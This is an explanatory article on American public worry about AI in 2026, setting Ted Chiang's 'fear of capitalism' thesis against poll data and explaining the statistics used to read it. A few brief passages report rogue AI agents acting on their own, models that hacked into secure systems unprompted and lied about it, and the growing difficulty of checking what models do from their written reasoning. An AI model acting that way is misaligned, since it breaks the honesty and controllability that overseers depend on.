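# Public concern about AI: telling worry about AI risk from worry about other things

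## What it means for a worry about AI to stand in for another worry

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the unease people report about what AI systems do now or may do later. Researchers measure it mostly with surveys that ask how much people worry about AI in general or about a particular harm, such as unemployment, fraud or human extinction. The share of Americans with negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over half in three years, according to the YouGov polling in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. Few commentators doubt that the unease is real, but they disagree about its subject. Some take the answers at face value, as beliefs about a technology. Others think that people who complain about AI are mostly complaining about their employers, the very rich, the government or their electricity bills.

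A stated concern is what a person reports when a pollster asks how worried they are about AI. It is substantive if it rests on a belief about a harm AI could cause and responds to evidence about that harm. It is a proxy worry if it comes mainly from something other than the person's beliefs about what AI may do. Many people probably hold a mixture of the two.

### The argument over what people fear

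The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known statement of the proxy view in 2021, on the podcast The Ezra Klein Show. Klein noted that many technologists and moral philosophers expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and worry that it would kill us all. He asked what that worry reflects. Chiang replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and said the same of most fears of technology. He argued that people would fear a new technology much less if the whole world ran on the principles of Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone and maybe a basic income. Most of what they dread now, he said, is that corporations will use the technology to cut costs and lay them off.

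Chiang's diagnosis is a plausible account of the fear of layoffs, but it is an odd answer to Klein, since free child care would not comfort anyone a machine was about to kill. Chiang could change the subject because he had just placed superintelligence far in the future, saying that software was simpler than an amoeba and would have to progress past ants, mice and dogs. His diagnosis therefore depended on a forecast that has held up badly. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), Nick Couldry relays a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company can rely less and less on its models' written reasoning to check what they are doing.

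Chiang had made a sharper version of the argument, aimed at technologists, in a December 2017 BuzzFeed essay, which New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) excerpts at length. Elon Musk had described an AI whose only task is to pick strawberries, and which ends civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought the story persuaded people in Silicon Valley because they were already surrounded by tech companies that behave this way. He allowed that the doomsayers' fears were "probably genuine", but thought they showed only that technologists could not conceive of moderation as a virtue, not that the threat was real.

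The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered that essay in January 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Alexander agreed that corporations and hypothetical superintelligences are alike in pursuing one goal hard and ignoring the rest of what humans value. But he argued that this resemblance is no evidence that one of them is imaginary. Stars resemble fusion power plants, and that does not prove that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. He also doubted that technologists were projecting their own faults onto machines, because anyone can tell such a story about anything. His example was that Einstein, a superstar who helped physics departments suck up money from the humanities, imagined black holes as stars that suck up everything around them. He added that the projection story did not fit the facts, since the worry about AI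 came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley took it up later.

Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism, not disputing AI risk itself. That reading is hard to reconcile with the line about a real threat. A stronger objection is that Alexander gave almost no positive argument that AI is dangerous and showed only that Chiang's argument for the opposite conclusion fails. Alexander was also replying to the 2017 essay, and part of his criticism does not apply to the 2021 remark, because the Denmark example is a prediction that the fear will fall if the economy changes, which could turn out to be wrong.

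Sanders and Schneier (2026) apply the argument to the public in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*. They quote Chiang with approval and divide complaints about AI into technological problems, such as models mixing up facts or falling for stupid tricks, and questions of incentives, such as who pays for the energy, who gets the benefits and whether publishers lose their revenue. In their example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors, and only market incentives decide which happens.

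The sorting is useful but imprecise. Sanders and Schneier count flattery by chatbots as a technological problem, for instance, but attribute it to the developers' choice to please users. They also barely address the fear Klein had asked about, beyond remarking that AIs have become better at staying within their guardrails. Yet in the essay's ending, which Schneier on Security carries in full, they say that pausing AI research or stopping data center construction fails to address the underlying social problems. They instead recommend taxes, antitrust enforcement and making companies pay their energy costs. That advice may answer the public's fear if it is about incentives, but asking for a pause makes much more sense if a good part of the fear is about what the systems themselves might do.

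In April 2026, the behavioural scientist Caroline Orr Bueno said in a Newswav news story that AI leaders are out of touch if they think hostility to AI comes mainly from fear of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Orr Bueno granted that some people have that fear, but thought most of them worry far more about pay and utility bills.

The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, gives five overlapping explanations. AI companies themselves said their product would do terrible things, as when Anthropic's chief executive said it could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Employers and search engines force AI on people who did not ask for it. Data centers take land, water and power. Tech firms had lost the public's trust before ChatGPT appeared. People also link AI with the oligarchs who promote it. Krugman denies that the public always reacts this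 way to new technology. Americans in 1999 felt very positive about computers and the internet, and in 2015 71% said tech companies had a positive effect on the country. This history is a problem for Chiang's view, though Krugman does not discuss Chiang. Americans liked the internet in 1999 even though their country was not much like Denmark, so their fear of AI must come at least partly from something that has changed since.

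### Three claims that "proxy" runs together

The claim that worry about AI is really about something else can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

A worry about AI can stand in for another worry when the person is really angry at something else, such as an employer or a government. Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* suggests something of this kind, that AI has become "a symbol or perhaps a focal point" for the feeling that a few tech lords make all the big decisions for their own benefit. So does the journalist Jasmine Sun's definition of AI populism in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, as a worldview in which AI is an elite political project to resist. On this reading, people would still be angry at the same billionaires for the same reasons if AI vanished tomorrow.

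A worry about AI can also be part of a general fearfulness. An anxious respondent will tick "afraid" for AI, crime, illness and war alike. Chapman University's yearly survey covers a long list of fears, so respondents can easily answer this way, and Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that more Americans now fear what AI might do to politics or the economy than fear climate change or running short of money. General fearfulness could explain why some respondents report more fears than others, but it does not by itself explain why more people fear AI than climate change, because an anxious person would tick both.

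It can also mean that the person fears a real effect of AI, but not the one the pollster had in mind. Orr Bueno's remark about paychecks and utility bills is an example. Someone who answers "very concerned" while thinking of a nearby data center has a belief about AI, which may be correct. Under the definitions above, that concern is substantive, and anyone who reads the answer as fear of extinction is misinterpreting it.

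This kind of misreading is easy because the phrase "AI risk" covers very different harms. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. In *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, a later column that appears on Portside, Klein gives the examples of scams, political campaigns and foreign governments that use AI to persuade. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that act against human wishes and that people cannot readily stop. Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse. It describes the size of a harm, while misuse and loss of control describe how a harm comes about, so the terms can overlap. Musk's strawberry picker is both loss of control and existential risk. An AI system that breaks into one company's computers against its owner's intentions is a loss of control but not an existential risk, and a group that used AI to design a plague would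 be misusing it on an existential scale. Unemployment fits none of the three terms well, because an employer who replaces staff with software is usually using it for its advertised purpose.

Experts and the public can even mean different things by the same words. A summary of podcast host Wiblin's interview about Pew Research Center surveys lists "loss of control" among the public's top fears about AI. Respondents meant, among other things, that society would be too slow to regulate AI and that they could no longer tell real from fake. A safety researcher who saw only the label would think the public shared their worry.

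Couldry's claim sounds like Chiang's but is quite different. Couldry accepts that AI may escape human control and threaten human survival, and blames capitalism for it, because companies develop extraordinarily powerful computation almost entirely for profit. Garrison Lovely makes a similar argument in the book *Obsolete*. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely traces both AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes to competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. Both writers see capitalism as a cause of the danger, whereas Chiang claimed that people who say they are afraid of AI are actually afraid of capitalism. A reader of Couldry might well hate tech companies and fear loss of control, and the hatred would be part of their risk model, meaning their account of the steps by which AI could cause the harm and how likely each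 step is.

### A cause of worry can also be a reason for it

A customer-service worker whose company is trying out chatbots has a motive to think badly of AI, because they need the income. They also have grounds to, because they have watched the chatbot answer calls. The threat to the job both causes the worry and justifies it. A finding that people in jobs exposed to AI worry more about it is therefore equally consistent with insecurity biasing their judgement and with their knowing something about their own work.

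Among Americans who earn under $50,000 a year, 56% fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on, according to IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026). The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, whom the article quotes, describes this fear as an inference from the last 20 years of technology, which leads many Americans to doubt that they will be among the winners. Calling the fear displaced economic anxiety would leave out this reasoning, which may be poor but can be argued with.

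Krugman's explanations have the same two sides. The companies' warnings frightened people, but they were also testimony from those who know the systems best. Krugman thinks the companies exaggerated to impress investors, which weakens the testimony but still leaves it some value. A follow-up, *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (Krugman, 2026), says people should be afraid because AI models have hacked into supposedly secure systems without prompting and lied about it. It then adds a "more prosaic" cause of the dislike, that AI enriches a few people and creates hardly any jobs. Krugman accepts both the fear of the technology and the economic grievance as causes, without choosing between them.

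Where a worry comes from does not settle whether it is correct. Alexander illustrated this in 2018 with therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she is projecting, and are then shocked to learn that he abuses the children. A good reason to worry may also exist without being anyone's actual reason. The Talking Points Memo post imagines a reader who says that of course the hostility is about inequality, given everything AI is doing to jobs and power bills. The post replies that what makes logical sense has "at best a highly uncertain relationship to popular sentiment".

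The distinction affects how companies and governments respond. If the worry had causes but no reasons, better marketing might be a sensible remedy. Krugman reports that Donald Trump sees it as a marketing problem and wants everyone to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls it "tremendously misguided" to treat the backlash as a public-relations problem. In the institute's *tech backlash reaches fever pitch*, she argues that if AI develops as the labs' chief executives describe, it will significantly affect people's jobs and sense of agency, which many people do not want.

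### Four tests

None of the commentators above tested their diagnosis, and most did not try. But the readings lead to different predictions, and four questions help to tell the readings apart.

One question is whether worry about AI differs from other worries. If answers about AI only reflect how anxious or angry a person is in general, they should rise and fall with answers about everything else. Researchers check this with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, you could work out a person's score on one question exactly from their score on the other. At 0, a straight-line formula doesn't help you predict one score from the other. A negative number means that one score tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation in people's answers to one question goes along with variation in their answers to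 the other. If the correlation is 0.3, that share is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%, so the other 91% of the variation in worry about AI would still need some other explanation.

Another question is whether the suspected driver, such as job insecurity, still predicts worry about AI once researchers hold other factors constant. The tool for this is regression, which fits an equation to the answers. A simple one is

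worry about AI = a + b × job insecurity + c × age + d × general anxiety.

The number b is how much more worry about AI goes with one extra point of job insecurity among people of the same age and general anxiety. Suppose b is 0.5 when job insecurity is the only variable in the equation and falls to 0.1 when general anxiety is added. Then most of the apparent link arose because anxious people feel insecure at work and also worry about AI. However, regression can only adjust for what researchers measured. It also cannot show the direction of influence, and worry about AI may well make people feel insecure at work. Nor can it distinguish a cause of worry about AI from a reason for it, since the customer-service worker would give a high b in either case.

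Chiang's own test is to change the driver and see whether the worry changes. Researchers cannot give the United States Denmark's welfare state, and comparing the two countries would not be enough because they differ in many other ways. Researchers get around this with random assignment, letting chance decide who reads, say, an article about layoffs and who reads something unrelated. With enough people, the two groups will be nearly alike in income, temperament and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a clear difference in their later answers must come from the article. But the changes researchers can make this way are small and short-lived compared with a welfare state, which limits how well such an experiment can test Chiang's claim.

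For now, a poll by Blue Rose Research gives a rough hint about Denmark. The firm asked some 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies hope for, and 65% rejected a world without work, according to *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026). Teslo thinks people sense that they would lose the leverage their labour now gives them. If so, a generous safety net would not remove the fear, because people partly fear depending on one. But respondents may also have pictured a world without work under the economy they know, without a Danish welfare state, in which case the result is only weak evidence against Chiang.

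A worry that is really about AI should respond to evidence about AI. A person who fears that AI systems will escape human control should worry less after seeing good evidence that engineers can reliably shut them down, and more after seeing good evidence that they can't. If the worry is really about billionaires, neither finding should change it much. But a worry that doesn't change may still be about AI. The person may have already known the evidence, or may distrust AI companies and so have a sensible reason to ignore their reassurances.

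All four tests leave analysts a lot of freedom, and Alexander's complaint about hunting for resemblances applies to statistics too. If an analyst tests twenty suspected drivers of worry, none of which matters, at the usual threshold, which gives a false positive one time in twenty, they should expect to find one "significant" driver by chance and can easily think of an explanation for it. The standard protection is preregistration, in which researchers file a public, dated plan before they see the data. The plan states what they expect to find, how many people they will survey and which analysis they will run, so that readers can tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards.

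## What polls find people worry about

Most of the figures that commentators quote come from polls, and a poll's percentages don't show why people are concerned. If 73% of adults say they are concerned, the reason could be that they have all read about misbehaving AI systems or that they all resent their employers. Polls can still make some explanations less plausible. Many people also say that AI must stay under human control, which is hard to explain if the public cares only about pay and electricity bills.

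### What the 2026 polls found

Quinnipiac University released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll of adults, on September 30, 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and do things nobody wanted. The poll found that 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who are very concerned, while 25% are not so concerned or not concerned at all.

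The question contains two hedges, "could" and "potentially", so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say they are somewhat concerned. It also doesn't specify how AI would threaten anyone. Someone thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a plague gives the same answer as someone thinking of machines that resist being shut down, so the 73% includes concern about both misuse and loss of control.

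Quinnipiac tried to separate the two worries by asking which concerns people more. 52% of adults said humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about human users. That slightly overstates the result, because the question measured how many people chose each answer, not how strongly they felt. Many people also have both worries. Only about 48% of adults gave an answer other than "humans", so at least about 25% must be among the 73% who are concerned about human survival and also be more concerned about human users.

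The same poll found that 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expect more good. Some 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% would make those companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) similarly found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

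The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% think AI is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. Most people also gave high importance to environmental harm and economic growth, about half to innovation, and slightly fewer to competition with China.

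People can rate every aim on such a list very important without having to choose between them, so the ratings don't measure what anyone would give up for human control. The two leading worries also overlap, because if 80% want control and 80% want workers protected, at least 60% must want both. Commentators who argue over whether the public fears rogue machines or layoffs are therefore often arguing about the same people.

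Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. This is economic insecurity, but it is also a belief about what a particular AI system will do, so his concern looks substantive, which the percentages alone would not have shown.

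The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has the longest series of the major polls covered here. On June 22–28, 2026, it asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full question. Of those surveyed, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. The question measures whether concern outweighs excitement, not how strong either feeling is, so someone who is mildly uneasy and not at all excited counts as "more concerned", while someone who is both thrilled and terrified counts as "equally". It also doesn't mention any particular harm. In response to a separate question about employment, 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years.

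### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in wording matter a lot in questions about human extinction. Earlier in 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology will cause the end of the human race. Only 41% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 73% in Quinnipiac's poll. Some of the gap may come from the polls' different dates, or from YouGov asking about "a technology" without naming AI. But "will cause the end" is also a much stronger phrase than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten".

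The share falls again when people judge how likely extinction is rather than how they feel about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between May 29 and June 3, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Earlier, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, meaning that half of the respondents gave a number at least that high. Either figure could therefore be reported as the typical American's estimate.

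These results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% should say it isn't likely, but could still reasonably be very concerned about it. So it would be a mistake to quote the 73% as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone.

Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as another option a year later, the share who chose to stop was less than half as large. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to the institute's survey also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many apparently endorsed both a pause and something milder. The people who support a pause in such polls probably include many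 who want more caution but would settle for less than a pause.

When a poll gives people a list, large majorities often agree with nearly every item. In YouGov's survey on technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies are trying to encourage, 78% said replacing human workers and 78% said giving themselves more power, but 71% also said scientific and medical advances and 68% said making tasks easier. These figures mean that at least 49% of adults chose both replacing workers and advancing science. Reporting only the negative answers or only the positive ones would therefore give a misleading picture of how the public sees AI.

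Open questions let people answer in their own words, which avoids suggesting worries to them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed with the statement to explain why. Many said that other problems were more urgent, but the researchers warned that such reasons may be rationalizations that people come up with after reacting to the statement. The warning applies equally to people who are worried about AI. Someone who dislikes AI because it reminds them of a boss they hated may well say, sincerely, that they are worried about misinformation.

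People are also less negative about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society or the economy. In February, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Of these, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 31% expected one on themselves, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). A Fox News poll of voters in April found the same pattern (Balara, 2026). Voters said AI hurts rather than helps US job creation by 56% to 21%, the national economy by 42% to 27%, people's daily lives by 38% to 33%, and their own personal lives by 30% to 26%.

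Worries about work follow this pattern too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release from March with almost the same title, found that 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs. But only 30% of employed people feared it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year before, according to TechSpot. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem readier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine being hurt by it themselves.

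The two answers are consistent. If AI removed one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers could also be right in expecting to keep theirs. The gap would be suspicious only if AI removed far more jobs than there were people who expected to lose one. The general worry may still be partly shallow, something people pick up from the news and don't apply to themselves.

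The same caution applies to the best-known low number on AI worry, Rethink Priorities' 2023 finding that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. People can believe a disaster is quite possible without thinking about it often, as many people who live near a fault line do. Low daily worry is therefore poor evidence that people who express concern to pollsters don't mean it, but much better evidence about how far that concern is likely to affect what they do.

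### Concern that does not become a priority

An issue's salience is how readily people think of it, and how much weight they give it against other issues, without being prompted. AI had low salience in mid-2026. In The Argument's poll, just 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Jain points out that 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two.

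If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it without making AI a top issue, only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. That is about a third of the 6% who prioritized AI, though with numbers this small, rounding alone could move the share by ten points. Voters who prioritized AI may therefore have been hardly more likely than other voters to expect extinction, and most of them apparently prioritized it for other reasons.

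Jain's headline says that these voters "don't care", which is one explanation. They might also expect extinction to be far off, doubt that any politician could prevent it, or have given a quick answer because they had never thought about it before the pollster asked. Voters who had never thought about it are barely concerned, but they can't be distinguished in a ranking of issues from those who have given up on politicians and may be terrified. Two slots also leave little room for anything beyond prices and health care.

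As the November midterms approached, voters' top priorities were still the economy, health care and the Iran war, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, and that 72% in a separate poll opposed an AI data center in their own community. People who rank AI low as a national issue may therefore have strong views about it when it comes to their town, though they may also object to a data center's noise, water use and effect on power bills.

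Few people name AI as a top concern, which is weak evidence against the view that AI serves as an outlet for economic anger. People who are angry about the cost of living can tell pollsters so directly, without needing AI as a substitute, and far more people name the cost of living than AI. But people can be angry about more than one thing, and someone who ranks prices first may still answer a question about AI with prices in mind.

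### Who has become more worried

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys provide only a snapshot. Pew's question is an exception, although its wording was slightly different in 2021, when it described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do. Pew used the present wording in December 2022 and got almost the same result as in 2021, so the change probably made little difference.

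The table, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
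| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The total has barely changed since, even though AI systems have become far more capable, so concern does not simply follow what AI can do. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, and these changes cancel out in the total. Margins of error are wider for age groups than for the whole sample, but both changes are large and have continued over several surveys.

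Young people have an obvious reason to worry, since they are looking for their first jobs. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, which fits a worry about AI's effect on work. Among people aged 50 to 64, that share also rose a little, from 69% to 72%, but their overall concern fell. Expecting AI to reduce jobs is evidently different from feeling more concerned than excited about it.

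Polls differ on which age group is most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, so an explanation based on any one age gap would be unreliable. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Gen Z was the most pessimistic. In a CBS poll of 2,064 adults in May, younger people were less likely than older people to expect a reduction in jobs, and CBS News (2026) suggested that their familiarity with AI might explain it. In the same month, YouGov (2026) found young adults more likely than older ones to think AI would create economic gains for everyone, but also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on.

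Other surveys show different recent trends. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, attitudes toward AI improved for two years before they cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Fox News found 63% extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over the same period, the share who expected more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Whether concern appears to have been steady, falling or rising in 2025 therefore depends on the survey question.

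Anger about AI may be rising faster than worry. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. Half say they are worried, as do 48% of people who use AI every day, so unfamiliarity can't be the main cause. People are usually angry at someone, so the rise in anger supports the idea that concern about AI is really about its owners better than the worry does. But people can also be angry at a company because of what its product does.

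Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries in Pew's comparison, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). People in those countries can use much the same chatbots, so the extra American worry must come from something else, such as the news, employers' plans or the data centers going up nearby.

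### Parties

Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. Republicans had been more likely since 2021 to say they were more concerned than excited, but by June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 2026.

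The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the subject. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too quickly, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control and the protection of workers. Republicans can want humans in control without disagreeing with President Donald Trump, but he has opposed slowing AI down, so party loyalty probably explains some of the gap on speed.

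The clearest split between liberals and conservatives is over fear of extinction. In 2023, the two groups were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity, at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. AI advanced at the same speed for both groups, so their concern should have moved in the same direction if it had depended only on that progress.

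Politics has therefore probably affected concern among liberals, conservatives or both. The percentages are compatible with several explanations. Liberals may have come to associate AI with a president they oppose, which would make part of their increase a proxy worry. Or the evidence may have pushed everyone toward more concern, but conservatives discounted it because their side favored building AI quickly. In that case the liberal increase would be substantive, and politics would have kept conservative concern from rising. The two groups may also have seen different news.

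### Whether the incidents with AI agents raised concern

If worry about AI is really about AI, news that agents have misbehaved should increase it. The polls give only weak evidence on whether it did. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in September, so it did not rise after the warnings about rogue agents. But those warnings give people little reason to expect more harm from AI in daily life. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better measure, but there is no reading from before the warnings to compare with the 73%. Pew finished its interviews in June, too early to capture the autumn's news.

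Comparing different pollsters' results would be worse than having no trend at all. YouGov found 71% saying "too fast" in May and AP-NORC found 64% in September, which looks like a fall in concern during a summer of alarming news. Nearly all of the difference is among Republicans (68% in May and 54% in September), while Democrats barely differ (77% and 76%). Republicans may have moved toward Trump's position, or the difference may come from the two organizations' different panels of respondents and methods.

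Even a clear rise in worry after such an incident would not by itself show that the incident caused it. If worry about AI acting on its own rose while worry about privacy and jobs stayed level, that would be good evidence that people were responding to the incident. If all these worries rose together, a darker general mood or more coverage of AI would explain the rise just as well. Experiments are better suited than polls to measuring the effect of news.

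Repeating survey questions can at least show whether answers have changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July the same core questions about AI. Another wave after the autumn could show whether concern rose most among people who had heard about the rogue agents, though people who follow such news may differ from everyone else in other ways.

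## Whether people tell one AI risk from another

Someone who tells a pollster they are extremely concerned about superintelligence may have thought about it, or may just dislike AI and answer "extremely concerned" whatever AI risk the pollster names. In the second case, their answer is poor evidence of what they believe about superintelligence. The polls give some reason to suspect that this happens, since large majorities said they were concerned about nearly everything on YouGov's list.

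### A model of the answers

Psychologists usually approach the problem with a factor model, which splits each answer into parts:

answer = loading × general concern + specific part + error.

General concern is a person's overall worry about AI. The loading is how strongly answers to a particular question reflect that worry. The specific part is what the person thinks about this risk only, and the error covers misreadings, slips and passing moods. Researchers put the answers and general concern on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading is then the correlation between the answer and general concern, and its square is the share of the variance in answers that general concern explains.

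If the specific parts and errors of two questions are unrelated, the answers are correlated only through general concern, and their correlation is the product of the two loadings. Suppose the question on superintelligence has a loading of 0.8 and the question on job losses has one of 0.6. The answers will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and general concern will explain 64% of the variation in answers about superintelligence and 36% in answers about job losses.

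In practice, researchers start with the observed correlations and look for the loadings that would reproduce them. They call the component that the answers share the "general concern factor", but it could reflect a view about AI, a gloomy temperament or a habit of ticking the last box.

### What sixteen worries have in common

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 people in the United States that Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated 16 possible concerns, shown in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The concerns included low-quality AI content, plagiarism, weaponized drones, superintelligence and the possibility that AI systems suffer. Every pair of concerns correlated positively, the average correlation was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about 50% of the variance.

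Travis M. presents the correlations and the factor analysis as two tests that both support the idea of an overall level of concern. They are closer to one test done twice. On the standard scale each of the 16 answers has a variance of 1, which makes 16 in total. The analysis looks for the weighted combination of answers that captures as much of that total as possible, and the amount it captures is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.48, each row of the table would contain a single 1 (the question's correlation with itself) and fifteen entries of 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue would be the sum of a row:

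1 + 15 × 0.48 = 8.2.

Dividing 8.2 by 16 gives about 51%, so anyone who knew the average correlation could have predicted the 50%.

The other fifteen eigenvalues would each be 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, which is why the study's chart shows one tall bar followed by a row of short ones. But the chart would still seem to show one dominant factor if the average correlation were only 0.2. The first eigenvalue would then be 4 and the others 0.8, and the first factor would account for just a quarter of the variance.

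If all the loadings were equal, each would be the square root of 0.48, or about 0.69. Knowing exactly how concerned someone is about AI in general would then explain 48% of the variation in answers about superintelligence. The figure of 51% is slightly higher because the eigenvalue also counts each question's correlation with itself. The other 52% of the variation would be a mix of specific beliefs and error. For example, one participant may have read about voice-cloning scams and regard superintelligence as science fiction, while another may have clicked the wrong box.

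Respondents answered each question only once, so the study can't separate stable opinions about particular risks from noise. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help. If their two answers to the same question correlated at 0.70, say, and their general concern had not changed, then 22% of the variance (0.70 − 0.48) would be a stable opinion about that particular risk and 30% would be noise.

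The shared half doesn't reflect only general concern either. Some of it may come from response style, a person's habit of using a rating scale the same way whatever the question. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, and others readily choose "extremely". Because all 16 questions used the same scale in the same direction, this habit affects every answer and can't be distinguished from general concern. If it produced 15% of the variance in each answer, a true average correlation of 0.33 would appear as 0.48. Shuffling the questions doesn't reduce this effect. A better precaution is to mix in statements that a worried person should reject, such as "AI companies are careful enough", because people who agree with everything will then contradict themselves.

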